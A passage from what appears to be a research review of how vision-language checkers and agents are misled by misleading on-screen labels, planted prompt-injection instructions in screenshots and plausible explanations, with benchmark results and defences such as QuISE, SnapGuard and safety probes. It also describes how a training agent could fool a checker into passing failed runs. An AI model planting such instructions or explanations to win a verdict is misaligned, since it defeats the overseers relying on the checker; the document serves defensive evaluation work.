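The rates rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and levelled off. Small differences above that size are probably noise, because two sets of results for Qwen3-VL-4B at 20 pixels gave 48.2% and 43.4%. Heavy blur lowered the rate to 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to about a quarter for Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B.

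Legibility explains the low rates for the smallest letters, but it can't easily explain why GPT-4o complied with 36% of the requests given as text and only 6% of those shown in an image in clear letters 28 pixels high. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem less likely to act on requests in an image than on requests given as text, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B complied with both at almost the same rate.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two separate embedding models, which turn text and images into comparable vectors, to measure the distance between each image and the same words as plain text. The attack worked more often when this distance was smaller, with correlations between distance and success rate of −0.71 to −0.93 across the twelve letter sizes. Much of this correlation probably comes from the smallest letters, since success rates hardly changed above 10 pixels.

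This experiment measures whether a model complies with a harmful request, not whether it is misled by a false label. A model could refuse an instruction in a screenshot and still treat "Payment complete" as true. The study does show that the effect of moving words into an image depends on the model, so a company can't assume that a checker discounts text on the screen.

### Defences and what they cost

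Covering up the misleading words works well when the task doesn't require reading them. Lu and colleagues altered the added text in 600 attacked images and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B on the results. The models' average accuracy was 88.9% on the original images and 57.1% on the attacked ones. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring it or using a different font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while removing or replacing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. The models were reacting to what the words meant, and mainly to words relevant to the question.

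Their defence, QuISE, uses this finding and needs no access to the model's internals. The model first lists the text in the image and picks out any that might influence its answer. A separate text-detection program then locates that text. QuISE makes two copies of the image, replacing that text in each with different neutral words unrelated to the question or the picture. The model answers the question for each copy. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original image, because the question may have been about the replaced text.

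Lu and colleagues tested four VLMs on 8,558 attacked images. QuISE corrected 68–75% of the errors caused by the attacks and spoiled about 1% or less of the right answers. Overall accuracy rose from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and by about 30 points for each of the three open models. Asking the models to inspect suspicious text before answering corrected only 19–29% of the errors and spoiled 2–13% of the right answers.

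The defence hurts performance when the writing is genuine and the question is about it. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different numbers of edited copies. The last column gives the model's score on 1,000 questions that require reading text in clean images, as a share of its score without any defence.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Attack errors corrected | Reading performance kept |
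|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | none | 100% |
| One edited copy | 79.4% | 76.5% | 40.5% |
| Two copies that must agree (QuISE) | 78.0% | 73.9% | 80.5% |
| Three copies that must all agree | 77.4% | 72.4% | 83.2% |

QuISE replaces the selected text and checks for agreement. Deleting the text instead gave slightly higher accuracy under attack on the three open models, but it preserved 37 to 42 percentage points less of their reading performance.

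A payment checker would probably lose more than the table suggests. The reading questions have open-ended answers, so two edited copies will seldom lead to the same wrong one, but this is more likely with a pass-or-fail verdict, which has only two values. Suppose the checker correctly fails a run because of the notice "payment failed", and QuISE selects that notice as text that might influence the answer. With the notice gone, the checker may rely on the agent's closing message or on its expectation that payments succeed. If it passes 90% of such copies, and its verdicts on the two copies are independent, both will pass in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and QuISE would then replace a correct rejection with a false acceptance.

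Hufe and colleagues defended CLIP against misleading words by switching off some of its attention heads. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to the part of an image with writing in it. Starting from the top, they switched off each head whose removal made the model more resistant, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than 1%. They switched off no more than about a tenth of any model's heads. Accuracy on images with misleading words rose by up to 31 points. On most tests with ordinary images, accuracy stayed within a point of the original, and the largest fall was 1.7 points, on photographs of aircraft.

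Those ordinary tests don't require reading, so they can't show how much of that ability the model has lost. Hufe and colleagues call the model "dyslexic" and recommend it for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading. It might suit classifying skin lesions, one of the uses they tested, but not inspecting screenshots. The method also changes only what the heads add to CLIP's summary vector, so it might do little to protect a VLM that takes in the patch vectors.

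### When the label is usually right

Every note in SCAM is wrong and every question is about the object, so a model that ignored all the words would do very well. But an inspector has to read the words, separate what is written on a sign from what the scene shows, and decide how far the writing supports a conclusion about the scene. SCAM can't measure this ability, because a model that reads the note and sets it aside gets the same score as one that never read it.

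Outside these tests, most labels are true, and often nothing else in the picture shows what the labelled thing is. In a photograph of a jar of white powder marked "salt", the label is the best evidence of what the powder is. In SCAM, the clock is in plain view beside the word "taxi", so a careful look is enough to identify the object. On a payment screen, the failure notice and the greyed-out "Payment complete" are both text, so a model checking the screen has no object to compare them with.

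The answer format also hides the distinction. SCAM allows only two answers, the object or the word, so a model cannot report a clock with a note beside it. A company could ask its checker to transcribe each relevant piece of writing and identify the part of the screen it belongs to before giving a verdict. That would at least let a reviewer see whether the checker misread the label or misjudged its meaning.

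The choice of models is another limitation. The strongest VLMs that Westerhoff and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the only commercial model Lu and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1-mini. İncidelen and colleagues used newer models, but they tested transcription, not whether a false label changes an answer about the scene. The largest current models may well ignore a stray sticky note, as GPT-4.1-mini nearly always does, but we don't know whether they also withstand text tailored to the picture. SCAM's notes are also all in English.

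A company can test its own checker with matched versions of images, as SCAM does. It would collect screenshots of failed payments that contain words suggesting success, such as menu items, headings and steps not yet reached, and make copies with those words covered. The difference in the false acceptance rate between the originals and the copies would measure how often the words mislead the checker. The company would also need screenshots of successful payments where the same words do confirm the payment, because a checker that has learned to discount "Payment complete" wherever it appears would do well on the failed payments but reject many of the successful ones.

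## Instructions planted on the screens that agents read

Unlike a misleading label, visual prompt injection can work on a checker that has understood the page correctly. Researchers and AI companies usually test for it in agents that take actions such as sending emails or filling in forms.

### Why a screenshot doesn't show who wrote an instruction

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe an agent that works from screenshots as choosing each action by

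a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t).

Here p is the prompt, which contains the operator's and user's instructions, h_t is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, and x_t is the current screenshot. The model, π, takes all three and returns the next action, a_t. A stranger can't change p but can often change x_t, for instance by sending the user an email that the agent will open.

The software keeps the prompt separate from the screenshot, so the model has some indication of what came from the user. Within the screenshot, however, a stranger's sentence and the website's own text are both just pixels, with no record of who wrote them. An agent trained to disobey every instruction it reads in an image couldn't do much on a computer, because forms and error notices are full of instructions the user wants it to follow, such as to enter a postcode before continuing. The agent therefore has to work out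 from the wording and context whether each instruction serves the user's task.

A sharper screenshot helps a checker see that a label is greyed out, but it also makes a planted instruction easier to read, so better vision does not solve this problem.

### Early agents often obeyed

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email inbox. In each test, the user asked for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, and the page contained an instruction to do something else. Some of the planted tasks would leak private information, some would change or delete the user's files or send messages, and just over half would do both. The imagined attacker knew nothing about the user or the agent.

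The researchers counted how often an agent attempted the planted task and how often it completed it. Three language models classified each run from its record by majority vote, and the results matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. The table shows the share of planted tasks that each agent completed. Computer-use agents control the whole machine, while browser agents control only a web browser.

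| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
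| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The paper's headline figures, up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, are the highest values in this table. The 51% is for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on Messenger, and the same agent never completed a planted task on BBC News.

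The gap between the two kinds of agent doesn't measure the difference between reading pixels and reading page code. The planted text was both on the screen and in the code, and browser agents could use both. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't accept images, so it must have found the instructions in the code. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' lower rates to defences that Anthropic had built into its models and software. The two groups also faced different test cases. Only the computer-use results come close to a test of instructions read from pixels.

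A warning in the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and site and raised them for others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified about two thirds of the planted instructions on Booking.com and BBC News as attacks, but on email the two Claude models each identified fewer than 16%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. The researchers say this is because a planted request to send something fits in with writing replies but looks out of place in a summary. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 94.7% of cases on BBC News, where the user had also asked for a summary.

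### A detector that reads the screenshot first

An operator can also run a separate program that looks for planted instructions before the model receives the screenshot. SnapGuard, a detector of this kind that needs little compute, combines two signals. The first is the variance of the image's gradients, which are the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Ordinary web pages have a lot of varied fine detail, while many of the attacked images in the study were unusually smooth. For the second signal, SnapGuard extracts the text from the screenshot and from a copy with altered contrast, then searches it for phrases meant to trigger an action, such as requests for a password.

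Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 attacked images, covering eight kinds of attack, and 948 harmless ones. It detected 66% of the attacks. It raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless images on average, and on 14% of the harmless screenshots. It took 1.81 seconds per image and needed no graphics processor. GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, detected 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image.

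Some of the eight attacks alter a picture's pixels without writing any instruction, and GPT-4o detected almost none of these, which lowers its average. On each of the five attacks that use worded instructions, it did at least as well as SnapGuard, detecting 80–93% compared with SnapGuard's 70–82%. On the two sets taken from VPI-Bench, GPT-4o detected 89% and 93%, while SnapGuard detected 82% and 81%. GPT-4o is slower, but it may be the better choice for a checker that works after the run has ended, since speed matters less there than for an agent with a user waiting.

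False alarms would be the larger problem in practice. Suppose one screenshot in a thousand contains a planted instruction. Out of 100,000 screenshots, SnapGuard would flag about 66 of the 100 attacked ones and about 14,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 210 would be genuine. If its errors were independent, a run of 20 harmless screenshots would set off at least one false alarm about 95% of the time (1 − 0.86²⁰). Payment pages ask people to log in and click buttons, so they may well set off a detector that looks for such phrases.

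### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, it tested its models in four settings in the spring of 2026, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks that arrive through connected services, and Google published no score for Gemini 3.

Anthropic's tests include a graphical interface, where the model works with the screen directly. The attacks come from Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks over 200 attempts at each test scenario. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

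Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) continue the series with 14 scenarios. The percentages for Opus 4.6 match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the number of scenarios was probably the same. In the later rows, the safeguards are probes, which are programs that inspect incoming content and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. All the models reasoned step by step before acting.

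| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 (September figures) | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The improvement is large. Fable 5.1's 0.07% means two successes in 2,800 attempts.

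The most quoted result comes from the browser test. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios. That figure is correct, but it describes the model with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. Without either safeguard, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had a similar result on a revised set of 110 scenarios, where attacks succeeded in none with auto mode and in 10 without safeguards. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level.

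Gray Swan worked with British and American government institutes and AI developers to build the benchmark that compares companies. People wrote the attacks in public competitions, and the benchmark keeps those that worked against several models. In the July version, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

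By September the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than double its July figure. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%. Its failures were mostly in graphical interfaces, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero for other tools. The overall 1.0% therefore understates the risk to an agent that works from screens.

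Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's document for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection.

### Pixels, page code or both

Only some of these results concern instructions that a model read from an image.

| Test | How the planted text reached the model |
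|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, computer-use agents | Screenshots |
| VPI-Bench, browser agents | Screenshots, page code or both |
| SnapGuard | Images only |
| Anthropic, graphical interface | The screen, which the model operates directly |
| Anthropic, browser | Screenshots or the page's text |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Code, tool results and graphical interfaces |

Browser agents can read both screenshots and page text, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a model may treat the same words differently in an image than in text. Anthropic doesn't separate its browser results by how the model read the attack, so we can't tell from them whether screenshots are safer or more dangerous than page text.

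### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 26%. A 2% rate for one attempt is therefore very different from Opus 5's 2.0%, which covers 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.2%.

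Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, as the next table shows. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The predictions are approximate because the published single-attempt rates are rounded.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
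|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

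The main reason is probably that scenarios differ. If p_i is the success rate in scenario i, the average over n scenarios is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k],

which is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the simple formula. In the July test of Opus 5 in a graphical interface, for example, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is 15, and all 15 were in the same scenario. The success rate there was 15 ÷ 200 = 7.5%, and in the other 13 it was zero. Fifteen attempts at the weak scenario would succeed about 69% of the time, while any number of the same attempts elsewhere might achieve nothing.

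An average therefore describes neither kind of scenario well. An operator whose set-up resembles the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than 0.54%, and an attacker who finds that scenario has no reason to try the others.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes where agents summarise the messages. At a success rate of 0.1%, one agent would obey on average. But the agents would all read the same text and might run on the same model, so it is more likely that either hardly any or a great many would obey.

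### What the low rates depend on

Attack success rates depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. For the September document, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks. Against the same model, Opus 5 with reasoning on, the old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the new one in 90.93%. Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test, since it trained on the same scenarios used in the evaluation and real attackers seldom know their target so well. Anthropic reports no such retrained attacker for graphical interfaces, so the 0.07% for Fable 5.1 may be low partly because the attack is old.

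Reasoning before acting can also help a model resist these attacks. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks in the graphical interface succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.39% of attempts with reasoning switched off. Gray Swan later found that the model had been reasoning in those runs. The corrected rate without reasoning is 3.57%, with four of the 14 scenarios broken, compared with 0.18% with reasoning. Switching off a checker's reasoning to save money could therefore remove much of its resistance.

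The risk also depends on which model answers. When a filter suspects misuse, Anthropic's service passes some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. In the browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened when an older model answered. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks did, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

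The probes reduced attack success less in graphical interfaces than in coding. They cut the success rate against Fable 5 by about 75% in coding (with the older attacker) but by only 23% in the graphical interface. For Sonnet 5 with reasoning, the reductions were 70% and 35%. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, with 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards can work, but a result from one setting may not hold in another.

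All of these tests are demonstrations, even those with attacks that people wrote to win a competition. They measure how often an agent obeys once it has met a planted instruction, and Anthropic chose its browser environments so that the model always would. The risk to a user also depends on how often that happens:

chance of harm = chance of meeting an attack × chance that it works.

Reports of attacks on real users would be evidence about the first factor but much weaker evidence about the second, because users have nothing to report when an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it. A falling success rate in tests doesn't show that attacks are becoming rarer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

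### From agents that act to models that inspect

A checker that only returns a verdict can do less damage than an agent. Without tools, it can't follow a planted instruction to send or delete a file. The worst direct outcome is a wrong verdict, such as a pass for the unpaid invoice.

However, making a checker give that wrong verdict is much easier than making an agent complete a planted task. Agents in VPI-Bench often began these tasks but failed to finish them. Llama 4 Maverick attempted half of the planted tasks on email and completed 30%. A checker only has to output one word, so attempt rates are a closer guide to its behaviour than success rates.

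The result for email summaries may understate the risk to a checker that only reads. The planted tasks there asked for actions unrelated to summarising, whereas an instruction to approve a run concerns the decision the checker has to make. By Cao and colleagues' explanation, that should make the checker more likely to adopt it. Such an instruction may also look less suspicious than one to send away bank details.

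Auto mode's second program blocks dangerous actions, so it can't protect a checker that takes no actions. The probes could still inspect the screenshots. The results of Anthropic's browser test without safeguards or with the probes alone are therefore more relevant to a checker than the zero result.

VPI-Bench provides a little direct evidence about inspection. Three models judged the runs by reading records of agents that had encountered planted instructions, and they still agreed closely with human labels. This is encouraging, but the instructions targeted the agents, not the judges, and the researchers had told the judges what the planted task was.

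A checker also has one advantage over an agent because it never needs to obey anything on the screen. It only needs to treat "enter your postcode to continue" as evidence of how far the run had got. Its developer can therefore train it never to follow on-screen instructions, a rule that would leave an agent unable to do many tasks. The developer can test this by adding instructions about the verdict to records of failed runs and counting how many more of them the checker passes.

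The number of attempts may be harder to control. Anthropic points out that real attackers risk detection if they keep trying. An agent in training faces no such risk, since it produces thousands of runs and receives the checker's verdict on each. If text the agent typed on the screen happened to work on the checker as an instruction to pass the run in one failed run in a thousand, 10,000 failed runs would produce about ten false acceptances. Training would reward the agent for what it typed in each of them.

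## Experiments on models as judges of visual claims

An agent usually explains what it did, and a sensible explanation can make a checker more likely to accept a false claim, even if the agent plants no instruction on the screen. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using JUPE, their benchmark from October 2026.

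### The same answer with and without an explanation

In each test, a judge received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no answer key. It had to call the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted both "incorrect" verdicts as rejections. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation.

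The 250 questions cover medical images, charts and scenes that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini tried to answer 180 of them and got 84 right and 96 wrong. For the other 70, which are easy for most models, it wrote deliberately wrong answers. It also wrote the explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. For the 180 questions, these were the reasoning it gave with its answer, a plain justification written afterwards, and 82 persuasive versions based on 41 rhetorical techniques.

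The next table compares verdicts on the 180 questions without an explanation and with GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. The share of wrong answers rejected is 100% minus the false acceptance rate, and the share of right answers rejected is the false rejection rate.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, no explanation | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
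|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 63.5% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 13.5% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 34.4% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 33.3% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 12.5% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
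| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 34.4% | 60.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.4% | 40.6% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.9% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.6% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Average | 42.4% | 28.6% | 23.3% | 11.7% |

On average, the reasoning lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 13.8 points and the plain justification lowered it by 12.7. The persuasive versions had no larger effect, at 12.5 points. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique had added, and the ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. A filter that looks for pushy language in agents' messages would therefore probably miss most of the problem.

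Judges changed even confident verdicts. After calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it in 36–39% of cases when it came with a plausible explanation. They accepted it in 10% of cases when the explanation was empty, which roughly indicates how much verdicts vary for other reasons.

The judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even when no explanation came with them. The questions were hard for the judges, which answered only 52% correctly themselves. A checker looking for a plain error notice should do better, so the drop in the rejection rate matters more here than its starting level.

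The drop was smaller on the 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these correctly themselves, yet persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. A judge that can read a screenshot may still accept a false account of it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly but accepted about 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 20% with a persuasive one.

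### More lenient, but no worse at telling right from wrong

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the explanations also made judges accept more right answers. The judges could have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes between these possibilities.

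The theory treats a judge as if it scored each answer for how right it looks and accepted every answer above a threshold. Right answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the judge's discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative criterion means the judge is lenient.

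Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Then

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)].

Without an explanation, the averages in the table give z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46. With the reasoning, they give z(0.286) = −0.565 and z(0.117) = −1.190, so d′ = 0.63 and c = −0.88. The judges became much more lenient but no worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones.

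Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge before averaging, so their figures differ slightly from those in this example. The criterion fell by 0.45 with the reasoning, compared with 0.42 here. Discriminability rose by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.31, so it may not have changed.

The harm from this leniency depends on how much of the work is wrong. Suppose a judge with these average rates checks work that is right 95% of the time. Explanations would raise its accuracy from 75% to 85%, because it would reject far fewer right answers, but it would catch only 29% of errors, down from 42%. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had improved the judge.

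### The two exceptions

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, and this held for all three kinds of explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by about the same amount for plausible explanations as for empty ones, so their content hardly affected it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its discriminability rose by 0.22 to 0.50 with plausible explanations, but also by 0.29 with empty ones, so the arguments can't account for all of the gain.

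GPT-5.6 Luna was less resistant on a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, for which Grok 4.6 wrote the explanations. When wrong answers came with a plain justification, the share that Luna rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 92.5% to 90.8%, and the average for the twelve judges tested fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. These questions were easier to judge, so the effect of justifications isn't limited to material that judges can barely interpret.

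The researchers also set each commercial model's reasoning to the lowest level its provider offers. That level was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro and "minimal" or "none" for the others, so a little extra reasoning may have helped Gemini resist. The experiment doesn't show how commercial judges behave when they reason at length.

Six open models rated wrong answers higher when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Without a justification attached to the answer, reasoning raised their average rating from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a plain justification raised the average to 0.73 with reasoning and 0.70 without it.

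### Empty explanations, mismatched explanations and blank images

Two controls tested whether any text would make judges lenient. One was an empty explanation, a paragraph of general remarks about having examined the image carefully. Judges given this text were slightly stricter, rejecting 45.5% of wrong answers. The other was a mismatched explanation, the reasoning for a different question in the same field. Judges given this one rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of right ones.

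An explanation therefore seems to make judges lenient only if it supports the particular answer. An explanation that doesn't match the answer makes them less likely to accept it, even when the image shows the answer is right. For the same reason, a checker might reject a successful payment if the agent's closing message is confused.

The judges used the images, but plausible explanations still made them more lenient. Eleven of the judges repeated the tests with blank images. Without explanations, they rejected 42.6% of wrong answers and 25.9% of right ones when shown the real images, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. With blank images, the gap shrank to 5.6 points. Discriminability was also lower with blank images in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation condition.

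When the researchers merged the explanation and the answer into one response, the explanation's effect on six open models' ratings of wrong answers grew from about 0.14 to between 0.20 and 0.23. Agents' closing messages usually mix claims and explanations this way, which is a reason to extract the bare claim before asking a checker to assess it.

### Instructions that make judges stricter

Cai and colleagues tried five remedies, each a single sentence added to the judge's prompt. They tested ten judges with persuasive explanations.

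| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Warning that the explanation may cause bias | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
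| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The paper reports improvements of 25% and 13% for the two best results, but these are relative to the judges' 24.4% rejection rate without a remedy. The gains were 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points. Neither instruction brought the rejection rate back to its level without an explanation.

The averages also hide large differences between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's from 12.5% to 11.5%. Summarising the explanation first raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 30.8% to 41.7% and cut Gemma 3 12B's to 15.8%. A prompt that helps one judge may therefore do harm if the model is changed.

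Gemma 3 12B improved only by becoming stricter. It also rejected 24.8% of correct answers, up from 9.8%, and its discriminability works out to 0.64 both before and after. That may be a good tradeoff for a payment checker, where a false acceptance is usually the more serious error.

The test of the instruction to answer first was rather weak because the prompt allowed judges to output only their verdict, so they couldn't write down their own answer before assessing the candidate. Having judges answer and assess in separate runs, as in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' decomposed method, would be a stronger test.

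Withholding the explanation worked better on average than any added sentence. However, it also doubled the rejection of right answers.

### Judges that prefer the more detailed answer

Developers also use judges to choose the better of two answers, often to produce a training signal. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question about the park's name. One answer says the name isn't visible, while the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench. When asked the question directly, the model correctly said the image didn't reveal the name, but as a judge it chose the answer with the invented name.

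Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias, a preference for answers that go further beyond a minimal reply, even when they conflict with the image. To measure it, they asked GPT-4o which of two answers was more informative, without showing it the image. They then split the pairs according to whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer, and defined

informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where they preferred the less informative one.

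On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59.0 points. The second figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5%, because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, it would have been about 56%.

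More detailed answers are often longer, but length explains only part of the bias, which was still 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long. GPT-4o's own figure may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o also decided which answers were informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points with the same labels. Part of the gap may also exist because the pairs in which people preferred the plainer answer were harder to judge.

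Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point, and Zou and colleagues describe judges as nearly blind to images. JUPE's blank-image result seems to contradict this, but the tasks differ. When a judge compares two answers and people usually prefer the more detailed one, it can do fairly well from the text alone. The image helped more in pairs where the extra detail was misleading.

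In the researchers' remedy, BIRCH, the judge first corrects both answers by changing or removing whatever the image doesn't support. It then merges the corrected versions into one reference text, the anchor, and compares the original answers with it. The researchers also tested a simpler method in which the judge writes its own answer and uses that as the reference. These are GPT-4o's results on the same benchmark.

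| Method | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, people preferred the more informative answer | Accuracy, people preferred the less informative answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 points |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 points |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 points |

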